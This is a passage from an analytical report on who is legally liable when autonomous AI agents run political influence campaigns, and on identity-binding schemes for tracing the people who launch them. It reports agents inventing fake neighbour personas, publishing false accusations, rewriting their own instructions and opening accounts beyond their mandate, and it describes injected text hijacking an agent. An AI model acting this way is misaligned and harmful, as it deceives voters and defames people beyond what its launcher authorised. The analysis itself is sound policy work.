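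Model providers can also act before they know an operator's name. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the company banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts "likely originating from China". The word "likely" suggests that OpenAI acted without being certain even of the country. A court would usually need to identify the person or organisation before it could order a remedy.

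The terms also give launchers advance notice that they are responsible for the agent. Someone who accepts Google's language on supervision and then ignores an agent for three weeks cannot reasonably claim they expected Google to watch it. Few people read such documents closely, so the notice may not change much behaviour, but it weakens the excuse that nobody was responsible for checking an autonomous agent.

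### Duties that remain unassigned

The terms apply throughout a 21-day campaign, but they omit several necessary requirements, the most basic being to check the agent at regular intervals. The volunteer remains responsible after losing interest in the third week, yet the usage policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not require the agent's permission to expire or anyone to confirm that the volunteer is still paying attention.

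X comes closest to requiring renewed consent. A developer whose application posts through another person's account must get that person's consent again if the developer substantially changes the application's purpose or functions. An agent that shifts from praising candidate A to attacking candidate B may have changed its purpose in the ordinary sense, but the developer could argue that the software is the same and only its output has changed. The rule also doesn't apply to a volunteer who runs their own agent on their own account, because there is no separate account holder to ask.

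Nobody has a clear duty to tell the person who launched the campaign what changed while it ran, either. Google's notices cover violations it has confirmed. They would not necessarily mention that the model had refused a step, or that the agent had rewritten its instructions and opened new accounts. Those facts could matter most when a volunteer who launched the campaign is deciding whether to stop it.

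The terms also don't ensure that anyone keeps the evidence, and some allow or require its deletion. Anthropic's consumer terms let the company delete a user's material after the terms end. X requires developers to delete content from their own systems within 24 hours of its removal from the platform, and all X data within ten business days of losing access to the API. These rules help protect privacy, and the companies may keep their own records. But read literally, X's rules could require a banned launcher to destroy the list of posts needed to issue corrections.

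The largest omission in these terms is a duty to repair the harm a campaign causes. A user who is responsible for all of an agent's actions has not necessarily promised to correct its false statements or to tell voters that the friendly neighbour they talked to did not exist. X and Meta can remove the accounts, but their rules do not require anyone to inform the people those accounts talked to. The model provider can cut off the agent partway through the campaign, but its usage policy does not require it to warn the platform where the posts are still visible. If the user then connects the agent to another provider's model, the campaign can resume under terms with the same gaps.

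## Who is liable in law

Candidate B cannot enforce the volunteer's contract with X, but several laws protect people outside the contract. None of them makes the agent a defendant, because American law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. A claimant therefore has to find a person or company behind the post. Proving the claim is harder, because much of this law depends on what somebody knew or intended, and the person who launched an agent may know nothing about a particular post.

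No court appears to have ruled on an influence campaign that an agent ran largely unattended. Lawyers would have to apply general rules on defamation, negligence and elections, plus a few newer laws on AI and online platforms.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Bars the defence that AI caused the harm autonomously |
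| California's bot-disclosure law | In force since July 2019 | Prohibits deceptive use of undisclosed bots to influence votes or sales |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applicable since 2 August 2026 | Requires disclosure of AI interactions and some AI-written text |
| EU Digital Services Act | Fully applicable since February 2024 | Sets platforms' duties on illegal content and, for the largest, wider risks |
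| EU regulation on political advertising | Mostly applicable since 10 October 2025 | Requires political advertisements to name their sponsor |
| Section 230 (US) | Law since 1996 | Protects platforms from most claims over users' posts |

### The launcher

If the agent posts that B took a bribe, B's obvious claim against the volunteer is defamation. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), American public officials and candidates must prove "actual malice" as well as falsity and damage. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Under later rulings, recklessness depends on whether the defendant actually had serious doubts about the statement's truth.

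A volunteer who never saw the post had no doubts about it, so the rule, applied strictly, protects a volunteer who ignores the agent's posts better than one who reads them all. B could argue that letting software publish accusations without review was reckless, but a court would have to stretch a test designed for a speaker's own state of mind. B's case is stronger after a complaint, because if the volunteer reads B's denial and evidence and then lets the agent repeat the claim, the repetition is much easier to call reckless.

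Private individuals have an easier task, because states can let them win by proving negligence. If Scott Shambaugh counted as a private individual, he could argue that the launcher was negligent in letting an agent publish 1,100 words about a named person without review. He could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order GitHub to disclose what it knows about the account. But many states allow only a year to file a defamation claim, and his year would end in February 2027.

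Prosecutors have a heavier burden. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, yet "no one could be liable under current law". The same difficulty affects election offences that require a person to have acted knowingly. The difficulty largely disappears when the launcher ordered the deception, as the operator of the Bangladeshi news pipeline did, because the stored instruction is evidence of intent.

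Causation is a separate problem. If B lost the election and sought compensation for the loss, B would have to show that the posts changed enough votes to change the result, which nobody has shown even for large state operations. Damage to reputation is easier to establish, but B would still need to connect the post to the volunteer, and after three weeks the relevant records may be spread across several companies or already gone.

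### What AB 316 changes

California's AB 316 rules out one defence the volunteer might raise. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The law's definition of AI, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, is broad enough to include an agent, since it covers machine-based systems whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments".

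The law doesn't create a new claim, so B still has to rely on an existing one, such as defamation or negligence. *AB 316*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, describes the general negligence rule, under which people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. But TechNet, a technology industry group, and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the bill's prohibition "narrow but targeted".

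Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The California Legislature's later analysis, *AB 316*, records that amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain available. The volunteer therefore can't argue "the agent did it, not me", but can argue that nobody could have predicted that an agent told to build support would invent a bribe. A good lawyer could use much of the evidence about the agent's autonomy to support this second argument. The value of AB 316 will depend on how readily judges accept evidence used in this way.

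The second argument gets weaker the longer the agent runs. An attack on B might surprise the volunteer on the first day, but by the third week, after dozens of attacks and several complaints, the next one is easy to foresee. The agent's logs could help either side, depending on when the attacks began and what the volunteer received.

Evidence that others were at fault could also reduce what B recovers. In California injury cases, each defendant generally pays for losses such as damaged reputation only in proportion to its own fault. If that rule applied and a jury put 40 percent of the fault on a software developer B could not collect from, B might never receive that 40 percent of the damages for those losses.

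AB 316 is a rule for civil claims, so a prosecutor in California still has to prove whatever intent a criminal statute requires.

### The New Hampshire robocalls

The best precedent for tracing and pursuing the person who launches a campaign is a case involving telephone calls. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and encouraged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, admitted to creating the calls.

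The Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, decided that Kramer counted as having initiated the calls, although he had not placed them himself. Its test is whether someone was "so involved in placing the call" that they should be treated as the initiator. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, Kramer wrote the script, hired an acquaintance to clone the voice, chose the telephone number recipients would see and had another company send the calls to a carrier, Lingo Telecom.

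In May 2024 the FCC (2024) proposed fining Kramer $6 million for disguising the origin of the calls, and it imposed the fine that September. Lingo settled for $1 million in August, half of what the FCC had first sought, WBUR (2024) reported. New Hampshire also brought 22 criminal charges against Kramer: eleven for voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and eleven for impersonating a candidate, each carrying up to one year. A jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

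Kramer's lawyers argued that the vote was not a real primary because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that the message never claimed to come from a declared candidate. Jurors do not give reasons, but these arguments concerned the wording of the offences, not who made the calls. In the Nashua Telegraph's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025), Kramer says he will not pay the fine. By then, the carrier had agreed to pay more than Kramer had, although it had not planned the campaign.

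An agent would make such a case harder. The regulator could list four decisions that Kramer had made. Someone who tells an agent to "keep B's supporters at home" might make only one, leaving the script, voice and number to the software, but would still have chosen an unlawful purpose. The volunteer in the candidate A example had no such purpose, so a regulator would struggle to show involvement in a tactic the volunteer neither chose nor knew about. Federal law on disguised caller numbers also requires an intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value.

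### Disclosure laws in California and the EU

California's bot law seems to cover bots like candidate A's invented neighbours, but only when someone uses them to deceive people deliberately. *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, published by Public.Law, applies to people who use a bot "with the intent to mislead" others about its artificial identity, and with the purpose of knowingly deceiving them about the content of the communication to influence a vote or a sale. Someone who discloses the bot is not liable under this section.

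If the volunteer asked the agent for a dozen fake neighbours to spread false stories about B, the law would probably apply. If the agent created them unprompted and the volunteer never looked, there would be no intent to mislead. The law also permits bots that are disclosed as bots, even if the donor who paid for them is concealed. A bill to widen the law passed the state Assembly by 77 votes to 2 in June 2025, but a Senate committee held it back that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410*. A newer disclosure bill, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026, concerns customer service chatbots (GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026)).

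Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. Deployers, the people or organisations that use a system under their own authority, have a separate duty to label AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, which include politics.

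The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the provider's duty to mean that agents must also disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting". This would give readers the name they need for a complaint, but Article 50 mentions only the disclosure of AI. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission (2026) said in the accompanying communication that they would apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages.

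It is also unclear who owes the provider's duty when a volunteer connects OpenClaw to a company's model. The guidelines exclude general-purpose models and open-source components that are not complete AI systems. A court might decide that the OpenClaw program is a complete system, which would make its developers responsible. Otherwise, the volunteer who assembled the agent and put it into service could be the provider.

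The deployer's duty is clearer. Under the guidelines, someone can be a deployer without technical control over a system, as long as they decide what to use it for and how, so the system's autonomy does not excuse them. Deployers can omit the label only if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review must include fact-checking, and a quick approval does not count. Having a volunteer glance at a list of posts each evening would not be enough.

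But the same volunteer may be exempt as a private individual. The AI Act's duties for deployers do not cover "purely personal, non-professional activity", and the guidelines give deep fakes that individuals spread on social media as one example. If the volunteer worked under the authority of candidate A's professional campaign office, the office would have to label the posts. Two identical posts could therefore fall under different rules depending on whether the volunteer was under that authority, which readers cannot see.

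Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small companies. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority. B could do so without proving any loss, but a fine would not compensate B.

The EU also amended the AI Act in July 2026. The law firm Cobalt notes that the changes postponed other deadlines but not the start date of Article 50. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks that another part of Article 50 requires.

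### The client

A donor who pays for the campaign is less directly involved in the posts than the consultant who launches it. To hold the donor liable for a false accusation, B would usually need to show that the donor ordered or approved it, or controlled the consultant much as an employer would. People who hire independent contractors are generally not responsible for the contractors' wrongdoing. A donor who asked only for "online support" has a reasonable defence, especially if the consultant in turn left the details to an agent.

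A long campaign can weaken that defence, because clients expect reports. If the consultant's second weekly report lists a dozen invented neighbours and the donor pays the next invoice, B has evidence that the donor knew. But the report is hard to obtain. Anthropic could not establish who had commissioned the French agency's articles, because its records covered the agency's use of Claude and not the agency's invoices.

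Article 50 does not fill this gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company is not a deployer if it commissions advertising but does not decide whether or how the agency uses AI.

The EU regulation on political advertising covers the client directly. It defines the sponsor as the person at whose request or on whose behalf someone prepares or publishes a political advertisement. The advertisement must carry a label and link to a notice with the sponsor's identity and the amount spent. Firms that prepare or publish the advertisement must collect this information and keep records, and in the three months before an election they may not work for most sponsors from outside the EU. The rules cover purchased advertising space and can also apply to ordinary posts if somebody pays a consultant to produce them.

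An unpaid volunteer who expresses personal views would probably fall outside the regulation. Whether it applies is less clear if the volunteer's agent posts thousands of times in coordination with the candidate's office. Meta and Google stopped selling political advertisements in the EU when the regulation took effect. That reduces the number of paid messages whose sponsor the public can look up, and may encourage campaigns to use ordinary accounts instead.

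### The model provider and the software developers

B might prefer to sue the company whose model wrote the accusation, since it has more money than the volunteer and a known address. B could argue that the company was negligent or sold a defective product, but would have to identify a reasonable safeguard that the company omitted and show that it would have prevented the post. When an agent calls a model a thousand times, the company may hold all the evidence of a campaign without any employee having seen it. Proving that the company knew about the campaign is much easier after someone has reported the account.

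Two courts have reached different conclusions on whether a company is liable for what its AI writes. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against Mark Walters, a radio host. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings about errors and on the fact that the journalist who received the answer did not believe it. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. The court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business.

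Schneier contrasts telephone companies, which carry whatever people say and are not liable for it, with newspapers, which choose their words and are liable for them. A provider whose model runs candidate A's agent fits neither description well. Unlike a telephone company, the provider supplies the model that composes the accusation, but the launcher's software controls whether it is published on X. The German ruling only partly supports B, because it concerned text that Google displayed on its own pages.

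In October 2026, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, mainly in response to agents hacking into outside systems. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would face civil and criminal liability if it knew that an agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack. The bill would not help B, because a false post is not hacking.

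Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is broader. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue. The Trump administration says existing liability law works better than new rules. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's demand for regulation also put him at odds with much of his own party.

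### The social platform

In the United States, B has very little chance of winning damages from X. Section 230 prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of information somebody else provided. Courts have applied it even when the platform knew about a defamatory post and left it up. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that required large platforms to block deceptive AI content about elections, because it conflicted with Section 230.

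Section 230 probably does not protect a model provider, since its product helped to create the text, though higher courts have not settled the question. The volunteer might also invoke Section 230, which protects users who pass on other people's content, by arguing that the model provider supplied the accusation. B could answer that the volunteer helped to create the accusation by setting the goal and giving the agent an account.

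Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform is not liable for illegal content it hosts until it knows about the content, but it must then act quickly to keep this protection. A precise complaint from B can therefore change X's legal position immediately. The Act does not require platforms to monitor everything in advance. Much of candidate A's campaign would also be legal content, such as a post in which an invented neighbour praises a bus plan, because it defames nobody.

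Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce risks to elections, including risks from automated or inauthentic use of their services, and can face fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. This duty can cover a whole campaign even if each post is lawful. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including selling "verified" status without meaningfully checking who was behind an account. The Commission enforces these duties, so a candidate can supply evidence but does not control when it acts. The case against X took two years, much longer than a campaign.

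### Defendants in other countries

A claimant who has identified whoever launched a campaign may still be unable to bring them to court. The 2018 American indictment of the Internet Research Agency and its backers named thirteen Russians, none of whom has stood trial. Prosecutors dropped the case against one company, Concord, in 2020. Its lawyers had appeared in court and could demand evidence, while the company had little to lose from a conviction.

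The AI Act applies to deployers outside the EU if they foresee that people will use the output in the EU. This gives a regulator authority over an agency in Istanbul that targets voters in Germany, but the regulator could collect a fine only if Turkey cooperated or the agency had assets in the EU.

A US bill from 2025, the AI LEAD Act, would require foreign AI developers to appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary, developers that failed to do so could not deploy their systems there. The requirement would help people sue the maker of a foreign model, but it would do little against someone who launches a campaign with a model they have already downloaded.

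### Three theories of liability for agents

Legal scholars have proposed several ways to deal with the missing state of mind. One is to treat an agent's acts as those of its principal, the person it works for, as the law does when an employee harms someone at work. *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, 2024) argues that people should owe no less care when they use software than when they use a human. The volunteer would then be responsible for the accusation even without having read it.

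This theory works less well for wrongs that depend on malice. A newspaper can be liable because its reporter knew a story was false. When an agent writes the story, neither the volunteer nor anyone else has that knowledge, so attributing the agent's act to the volunteer does not establish malice. Ayres and Balkin would judge the conduct by objective standards instead. For example, a court could ask whether a human with the agent's notes would have known that the bribery claim was false. Whether this would satisfy the constitutional rule for public officials is an open question. Courts would also need to decide when an agent stops acting for its principal, as it arguably does when a stranger takes control of it.

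Strict liability avoids questions about care and intent. Weil has argued for applying it to some harms from advanced AI, and Trahan's draft would impose something similar on developers. The main argument for it is that whoever profits from a risky activity should pay for the damage, which gives them a reason to find precautions that a court would not think of. Strict liability would also compensate victims even when the launcher had done everything right.

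The US Constitution largely rules out strict liability for false statements. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed states to set their own standard for defamation of private individuals, but not to impose liability without fault. Candidates who sue for defamation have to prove more. Strict liability could therefore cover an agent that wipes a company's database more easily than one that makes false statements about a candidate. It could also deter honest volunteers, who cannot insure themselves as cheaply as a company can.

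A person is negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would have taken. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. If the agent makes one false accusation per 1,000 runs, or about one over the campaign, and each causes $10,000 of harm, the expected loss is about $10,000. The volunteer could set the software to hold every accusation against a named person for approval. Reviewing 60 such drafts at two minutes each would take two hours, or $60 at $30 an hour. This is far less than the expected loss, so a volunteer who skipped the review was careless.

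The same calculation also limits the duty. Reading all 10,080 posts would take 42 hours and cost $1,260. If approving the accusations already prevented 95 percent of the expected harm, reading the other posts would prevent at most about $500 more in harm, so the law would not require it.

Negligence does not cover the remaining 5 percent. If a launcher takes reasonable care and the agent still harms someone, the victim bears the loss. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. Courts also have no established practice for judging how often a reasonable person checks an agent. They could start from the advice that comes with the software, such as OpenClaw's recommendation to check the logs weekly, although that would be too rare for an agent that posts every half hour.

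Negligence with a duty to review accusations seems the most workable of the three for false political posts, at least for private victims. It fits the constitutional limits better than strict liability and gives launchers a specific task. For candidates, it would have to operate alongside the actual malice rule.

### Anonymous political speech

Disclosure laws face another constitutional limit in the United States. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets in Ohio against a proposed school tax, some of them signed only "concerned parents and tax payers". The state fined her $100 for leaving out her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down the law because people may have good reasons to campaign anonymously, including fear of retaliation. A law that required every political AI agent to display the name of whoever launched it would face the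 same objection.

The usual reply is that a state can regulate hidden automation without prohibiting the speech or unmasking the speaker. An "automated account" label doesn't identify the volunteer or change the argument about the bus plan. It corrects only the false impression that a neighbour is speaking. The Court has also been more willing to accept disclosure requirements when money is involved. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), it upheld rules requiring sponsors of election advertisements to identify themselves.

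This reply is sound in principle, but enforcement can undermine it. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo, in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), point out that a person accused of being a bot may have to give up anonymity to prove otherwise. A mandatory label is also compelled speech, and courts may demand a strong justification for requiring one on political messages. The case law also doesn't clearly separate one speaker from an invented crowd, since McIntyre campaigned almost alone but signed her leaflets in the plural. However, she did not invent separate people who could reply to readers, and a law limited to false personas run by software would prohibit much less than Ohio's did.

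American courts can also order a platform to identify an anonymous speaker, but they commonly require the person suing to support the claim with evidence first. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's highest court did not require a public official to prove malice at that stage, because a claimant can hardly prove the state of mind of someone they have not identified. B could therefore seek the volunteer's identity by presenting evidence that the bribery claim was false and damaging. An order would reveal only what X had recorded, perhaps only an email address and the IP address of a proxy.

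## Tying an agent's activity to the person who launched it

Shambaugh never learned the name of the person whose agent attacked him. He has called for rules on "ownership traceability" that platforms would have to enforce. Researchers have proposed several systems that would link an agent to a person or organisation before it publishes anything, which would give a court better evidence of who launched it than an email address.

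*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "identity binding" for confirming who somebody is and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. The paper compares this to car licence plates. A witness to an accident can write down the plate number without learning the driver's name, and the police can look the name up later.

### From an identity check to a post

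A complete version of identity binding for candidate A's agent would have six steps:

1. An issuer, such as a bank or a government office, checks the volunteer's identity documents.
2. The issuer gives the volunteer a credential, a digitally signed file confirming that the check took place.
3. The volunteer signs a second file that delegates limited powers to the agent. It might allow posts from one account until the vote, but no new accounts.
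4. The agent's software attaches an agent ID to every post. This number leads to a record of what the agent is and, for those entitled to know, who is behind it.
5. The platform and the model provider log what the agent does under that number.
6. The issuer discloses the volunteer's name only under a stated procedure, such as a court order.

Many people let an agent use their own login, and the platform then can't tell the agent's posts from theirs. The separate delegation in step 3 lets the log record both identities. It also lets a court compare the powers the volunteer granted with what the agent did.

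Anyone could copy an agent ID from one post into another, so the agent also needs a secret key to sign its actions. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, describes access tokens that work this way. Each request needs a new signature over details such as the time and the web address, so a thief who copies the token cannot use it without the key.

The log is good evidence only if the volunteer can't rewrite it after a complaint. One safeguard is a hash chain. A hash function, *H*, turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text, and each entry in the log includes the fingerprint of the one before:

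*h*ₙ = *H*(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

A change to entry 500 would alter every later fingerprint. The volunteer could still recalculate the whole chain on their own computer, so the agent should regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone else, such as the platform.

### Tracing the accusation against candidate B

Suppose the agent falsely claims in its second week that B took a bribe, and B complains to X. X learns from the agent ID that a verified person launched the agent, what powers that person delegated, and which other accounts use the same ID. X can remove the post without knowing the person's name. If the accounts of the dozen invented neighbours carried the same ID, X could suspend them together.

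The public learns only that an agent wrote the post and that a verified person is behind it, not who that person is. B can still reach the volunteer, because the intermediary that holds the name can use it without revealing it. Chan and colleagues include this option in their 2025 proposal. The intermediary could forward B's complaint and confirm delivery. The volunteer might then delete the post and publish a correction without B needing to know their name. A volunteer who ignored the complaint could no longer claim not to know about the accusation.

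B could then ask a court to order disclosure. The court would learn the volunteer's name and could also obtain the delegation and the logs, which are better evidence of responsibility than the name alone. These records could show whether the volunteer had prohibited accusations, and whether the attacks on B began with a new instruction or with the agent's own choice. In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues argue that anyone who examines such records should get only the detail they need, and that access to identifiable records should require a compelling reason, approval from an independent adjudicator, or both. For B's claim, that might mean disclosing the records behind one post but not three weeks of private messages from voters.

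Identity binding can also identify the wrong person. Otsuka and colleagues describe "puppeteering", in which text planted in an agent's input redirects it while its credentials remain valid. If a stranger took over the volunteer's agent, as an impostor did to another agent in the Discord experiment by Shapira and colleagues, the accusation would still carry the volunteer's agent ID. The court would have a person to question, but that person might also be a victim.

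### Revoking the credential

The volunteer or the issuer can revoke the agent's credential, but the agent keeps its access until the platform next checks whether the credential is valid. An agent that publishes ten posts every half hour could publish up to 480 more after revocation if X checked once a day, or up to 20 if it checked every hour. A newer standard avoids the wait by having the issuer notify every subscribed service as soon as it withdraws access.

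Otsuka and colleagues also describe a "token vault", which keeps the real credentials and gives the agent only a reference to them. The agent cannot leak the credentials because it never holds them, and the volunteer can end its access by cancelling the reference. An expiry date on the reference would also enforce a time-limited mandate, since the agent could not extend the date.

Revoking an agent's credential, like a ban, leaves published posts and scheduled videos in place, and it would have no effect on services that don't require a credential. The 2025 proposal by Chan and colleagues would link the agent's ID to those of any further agents it had created, so that one decision could stop them all.

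### Four designs

Four published proposals cover different parts of this process. The earliest, a 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues, combines agent identifiers with activity logs. It leaves open which outputs should carry an identifier, who should see it, and whether it should point to a particular agent or show only that some agent took part. Only an identifier for a particular agent would help B. The paper also proposes an "agent card" with details such as the agent's goals, its permissions and the people involved.

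Chan and colleagues' 2025 proposal adds identity binding and certification, in which someone vouches for an agent's properties, such as how closely a person supervises it. They warn that certifiers may do their job badly. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often did no checks, and one study found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than those without its seal. Dishonest people who launch agents may likewise be the most eager to have them certified.

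Also in 2025, South and colleagues proposed building on existing login standards such as OAuth, which lets a program act for a person without knowing their password. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this design as adding a token that contains the agent's identifier, a list of its capabilities and details of the delegation. A platform that already accepts such logins would have less to build than if it adopted a new system.

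Lin and colleagues propose a rival design. They object that this one relies on central identity companies, works poorly across separate organisations, and proves who holds a key but not which program is running. The last objection matters less for B, who mainly needs to find the person responsible.

| Design | What it links | Who could supply the name | Main weakness for tracing a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
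| Agent identifiers and activity logs (2024) | An action, an agent and its card | Whoever has access to the card | Does not settle who verifies the launcher |
| Agent infrastructure (2025) | An agent and a verified person or organisation | A trusted intermediary | Leaves open who may see the name, and when |
| Authenticated delegation (2025) | A user's login, an agent and its permissions | The company that runs the login | Depends on central identity companies |
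| Binding Agent ID (December 2025) | A verified person, a program and each step it takes | The institution that checked the person | Slow, with a permanent public record |

Binding Agent ID stores its records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. An approved institution checks the identity of the user who launches an agent. The user can then prove on the ledger that they passed through this check, without revealing their name. The ledger lists the agents linked to each user's number, with a fingerprint of each agent's program and settings.

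If those settings included the standing instruction, every edit would change the fingerprint, and the owner would have to register the new version. Investigators would then have a dated record of changes. Nobody outside the MJ Rathbun case has such a record for that agent's personality file. An agent that rewrote its own instructions would fail the check until its owner registered the change.

The system also checks the operator's face before sensitive actions. It converts a new image and a stored one into lists of 128 numbers, *a* and *b*, and accepts them as the same person if

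(*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖) ≥ *τ*,

where *τ* is a fixed threshold. A cryptographic proof then lets outsiders confirm the match without seeing either image.

The proof is weaker than it appears, because the launcher's own computer supplies *a*. Someone who controls that computer could submit a copy of *b* as *a*, and the two would match perfectly with nobody in front of the camera. Preventing this would require a camera that signs its images, or other hardware that the launcher can't tamper with.

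The proofs are also slow to create and can become very large. Lin and colleagues report that each proof took 15 to 40 seconds to create on an Apple M1 computer and less than a tenth of a second to check. At 38 seconds per post, the maximum of 10,080 posts would need about 106 hours of computing, which fits within three weeks. But in the test, which covered three steps of a task, the proof grew by about 250 kilobytes per step because it included the earlier history. If each post counted as one step and this growth continued, the last post would need a proof of about 2.5 gigabytes. Starting a new chain each day would limit it to about 120 megabytes, which is still far too large for a short message about a bus plan. The design is better suited to a few valuable transactions, such as the laptop purchase in Lin and colleagues' example.

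### Proof of a person and proof of a launcher

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person, and usually that they have not already registered with the same service, without revealing who they are. Chan and colleagues mention this kind of limited disclosure as one possible form of identity binding. The credential would make the dozen neighbours much harder to create, because each account would need a different human being. But if the volunteer's only account accused B of taking a bribe, B would learn from the credential that a real person was behind the account, but not who.

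Proof of who runs an agent, by contrast, does not prevent false crowds. A company could openly register as the owner of 1,000 accounts, and readers who did not check would still think 1,000 people agreed. A platform that wants to prevent false crowds and trace accusations therefore needs both kinds of proof, though not necessarily for every account.

People can also prove that they control an agent without proving anything else about themselves. When Shambaugh was looking for MJ Rathbun's owner, he asked anyone who came forward to send him a unique key and then publish the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This check would have exposed false claims of ownership, but because he allowed people to remain anonymous, it would not have given a court the owner's name.

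Moltbook's verification also mostly proves control of an account. According to *Behind the Prompt* (2026), owners verify an agent by claiming it through an X (formerly Twitter) account. This shows that someone controls the X account, which may itself be under a false name. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a person as optional. On 29 April 2026, the site listed 204,940 of its 2,888,068 registered agents, or about 7 percent, as "human-verified". The proportion was almost the same on 6 June.

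The 7 percent figure may understate the share of active agents that have a verified owner. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only about 185,000 agents, or 12 percent of those registered at the time, had posted or commented. It also cites an investigation by the security firm Wiz that traced 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. The number of verified agents is therefore a poor measure of how many people are behind them.

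Verification also doesn't reveal who wrote a particular post. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which collected data until the end of March, could not determine whether any given agent was autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one. Moltbook requires agents to pass a test before they can post, but the test is meant to keep humans out, and a person can pass it with a language model's help. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) found two spam campaigns among 228,684 posts from the site's first weeks. At their peak, the campaigns produced about 5,000 posts in one minute.

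### Standards and adoption

Businesses have adopted some parts of this system, mainly to control access to their own data. Block, a payments company, combines standards to give each running program a short-lived certificate. The certificate can show which program made a request, but not who told it to praise candidate A. Otsuka and colleagues also cite an industry survey in which only 21.9 percent of organisations treated agents as separate identities, while 45.6 percent ran them on shared access keys. If ten agents share a key, a log of its use can't show which of them acted.

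The standards were incomplete in April 2026. The US standards agency, NIST, had published a concept paper in February on how to authenticate agents, limit their powers and produce evidence that prevents someone from denying an action. The paper gave no guidance on how to build any of this. Also in February, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had started a separate programme to develop standards that work across companies' systems.

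A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, would link each agent's credential to a human or organisational owner. The draft was an individual submission, not an agreed standard, and its security section still read "TODO Security".

Google's protocol for communication between agents takes a lighter approach. An agent publishes a card with its name, its skills and the way others should authenticate to it. The publisher can sign the card to show that nobody has altered it, but no outsider checks whether what the publisher wrote is true. A dishonest consultant could therefore publish a validly signed card for an invented residents' association.

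The survey found no standard that covers an agent's identity from registration to the end of its work. Delegation is a particular weakness, because existing login standards can show that a person authorised one agent but become unreliable when that agent authorises another. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that could prove which person authorised an action at the third or fourth step of delegation.

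The EU may be closest to making the first two steps available to ordinary people. Its digital identity wallets are meant for citizens, not agents, but the volunteer could in principle use one to obtain a credential and then delegate powers to an agent. Platforms would still have to ask for the credential and record its use.

### Who the system would catch

Identity binding would work best on a careless hobbyist, who has no reason to use false documents. If MJ Rathbun had carried an agent ID linked to a verified person, Shambaugh could have sent the launcher a complaint on the day of the attack, and a court could have found out who the launcher was.

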